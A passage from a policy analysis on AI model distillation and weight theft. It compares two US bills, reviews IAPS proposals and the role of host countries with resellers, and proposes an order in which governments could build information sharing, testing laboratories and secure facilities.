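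The two bills don't fit together well. If both became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to finish its first assessment by the end of June, but NIST would only have to begin talking to industry by then. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have no deadline for writing the standards, only a year to publish them once they were written. Commerce would use the definition in H.R. 8283, and NIST might well choose a different one. The bills also cover different countries. The draft of H.R. 8283 targeted entities in China and Russia, according to The Straits Times. Johnson says the other bill concerns Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and MeriTalk adds Cuba.

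IAPS wants H.R. 8283 to require assessments for at least five years, because the bill's three yearly reports may be too few for a fast-moving industry. It also wants the bill to let Commerce share companies' information with other departments in confidence, since the officials who decide on sanctions might not otherwise see the evidence. Both changes are sensible, but a third proposal is riskier. IAPS wants Congress to declare that any entity identified under the bill has engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft, so that the government could use the sanctions in the 2022 intellectual property act. Whether a model's answers are a trade secret is the most disputed question in the field, and the clause would settle it for every identified entity without a court examining the facts.

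Common standards could also hinder research, because a cautious provider that followed a NIST checklist might block academics whose batches of test prompts look like distillation. NIST could reduce this harm by including an appeals process for registered researchers in the standards, with a named contact who can restore an account within days. In its March memo, IAPS expected small providers, cloud platforms and routing services to benefit most from a NIST framework, because they lack the expertise to design defences. They are also the least able to pay someone to handle appeals, so the standards should keep the process simple.

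### What a host country or a bystander can do

The United States could use all six capacities, and so in principle could China, whose developers also have weights that could be stolen. France's Mistral has already suffered a leak, but France lacks the NSA's intelligence reach and has too few AI laboratories for an exchange. It would do better to share a laboratory and a reporting desk with the rest of the EU.

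Singapore and Malaysia hold evidence about intermediaries, showing who registered a reseller, who pays for its servers, and which company rents a hall full of chips. American investigators can usually get these records only with local help, and Just Security accepts that breaking up facilitators outside China depends on foreign partners. CNAS wants Washington to send formal requests for legal assistance and offer technical training.

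A country where resellers rent servers could create an office with the power to order hosting companies to preserve their records within a day. Formal legal assistance between countries often takes months, and by then a reseller may have wiped its servers and reopened under a new name. The preserved records would stay in the country until a local judge decided whether to release them. The government could also require businesses that resell access to AI models to identify their larger customers, with a threshold high enough to exempt students and hobbyists.

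Host governments have mixed motives, because they earn money from data centres and want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The United States can penalise companies in host countries when it loses patience, as Commerce did on 23 November when it put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, although those cases concerned chips. A host that limited itself to fraud and stolen credentials, which are crimes almost everywhere, could act against the worst resellers without deciding whether distillation is theft.

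A country with neither AI companies nor many data centres has less reason to act. If a Chinese firm distils an American model and gives the result away, a hospital in Kenya or Peru gets a good model for free. The country still has an interest as a customer, because a copied model may lack the original's safety measures, and later American sanctions could disrupt services that a ministry has built on it. Its government could ask suppliers to declare which models theirs derive from, and look up other countries' test results.

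A country with no AI industry to protect might also be the best home for a laboratory, because an institute there would find it easier to convince both sides that it was neutral. In NSPM-11, the president told the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with allies and partners, as appropriate. A government that receives such findings should ask for evidence it can check. With 40 questions and the source model's answers, it could repeat a test in an afternoon rather than take an agency's conclusion on trust.

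### What to build first

Governments should start with capacities that also help against hackers, spies and fraudsters, because these are safer investments than measures aimed only at distillation. Toner argues that such narrow measures could easily do net harm, for example by diverting people from detecting Chinese use of American models in cyberattacks. It is also still unclear how much distillation matters and how far anyone can prevent it.

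The cheapest step is for the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance on sharing signs of distillation, which they could do without a new institution or action by Congress. With that guidance in place, the Frontier Model Forum could open its exchange to xAI, the cloud providers and the routing services. Congress should also renew the 2015 information-sharing act, because companies use it against every kind of cyber threat. Meanwhile, providers should keep the full questions and answers from accounts they ban for distillation, for use in later tests of suspect models.

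Intelligence support can grow at the same time, since the agencies already have orders to provide it. It will be more useful once the exchange works, because a tip about one reseller can then reach every company that reseller has deceived. A federal law requiring companies to report stolen weights is also worth passing early, because it would impose little burden and even a poorly monitored company sometimes notices a theft.

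The laboratory should start with open models, because anyone can check its work on them and a mistake does limited damage. It could spend its first year on models whose ancestry is known, publish its error rates, and then take on a real dispute such as the Pangu case. Owners of closed models could register hashed fingerprints from the beginning, at almost no cost.

A standing assessment should come after this, even though Congress has a more complete bill for it than for the other capacities. If a department had to judge a firm today, it would have the companies' totals, some secret intelligence and no independent tests. A year or two later, it could compare signals from several providers with the results of a blind trial and the records of a reseller in Singapore. The assessment should then cover weight theft, unlicensed derivation and distillation. H.R. 8283 does not currently cover all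 three.

Secure facilities will open last, so governments have to start planning them now. Until they open, a public laboratory should refuse to hold any company's closed weights. A developer that reports no thefts may have no way of noticing one.
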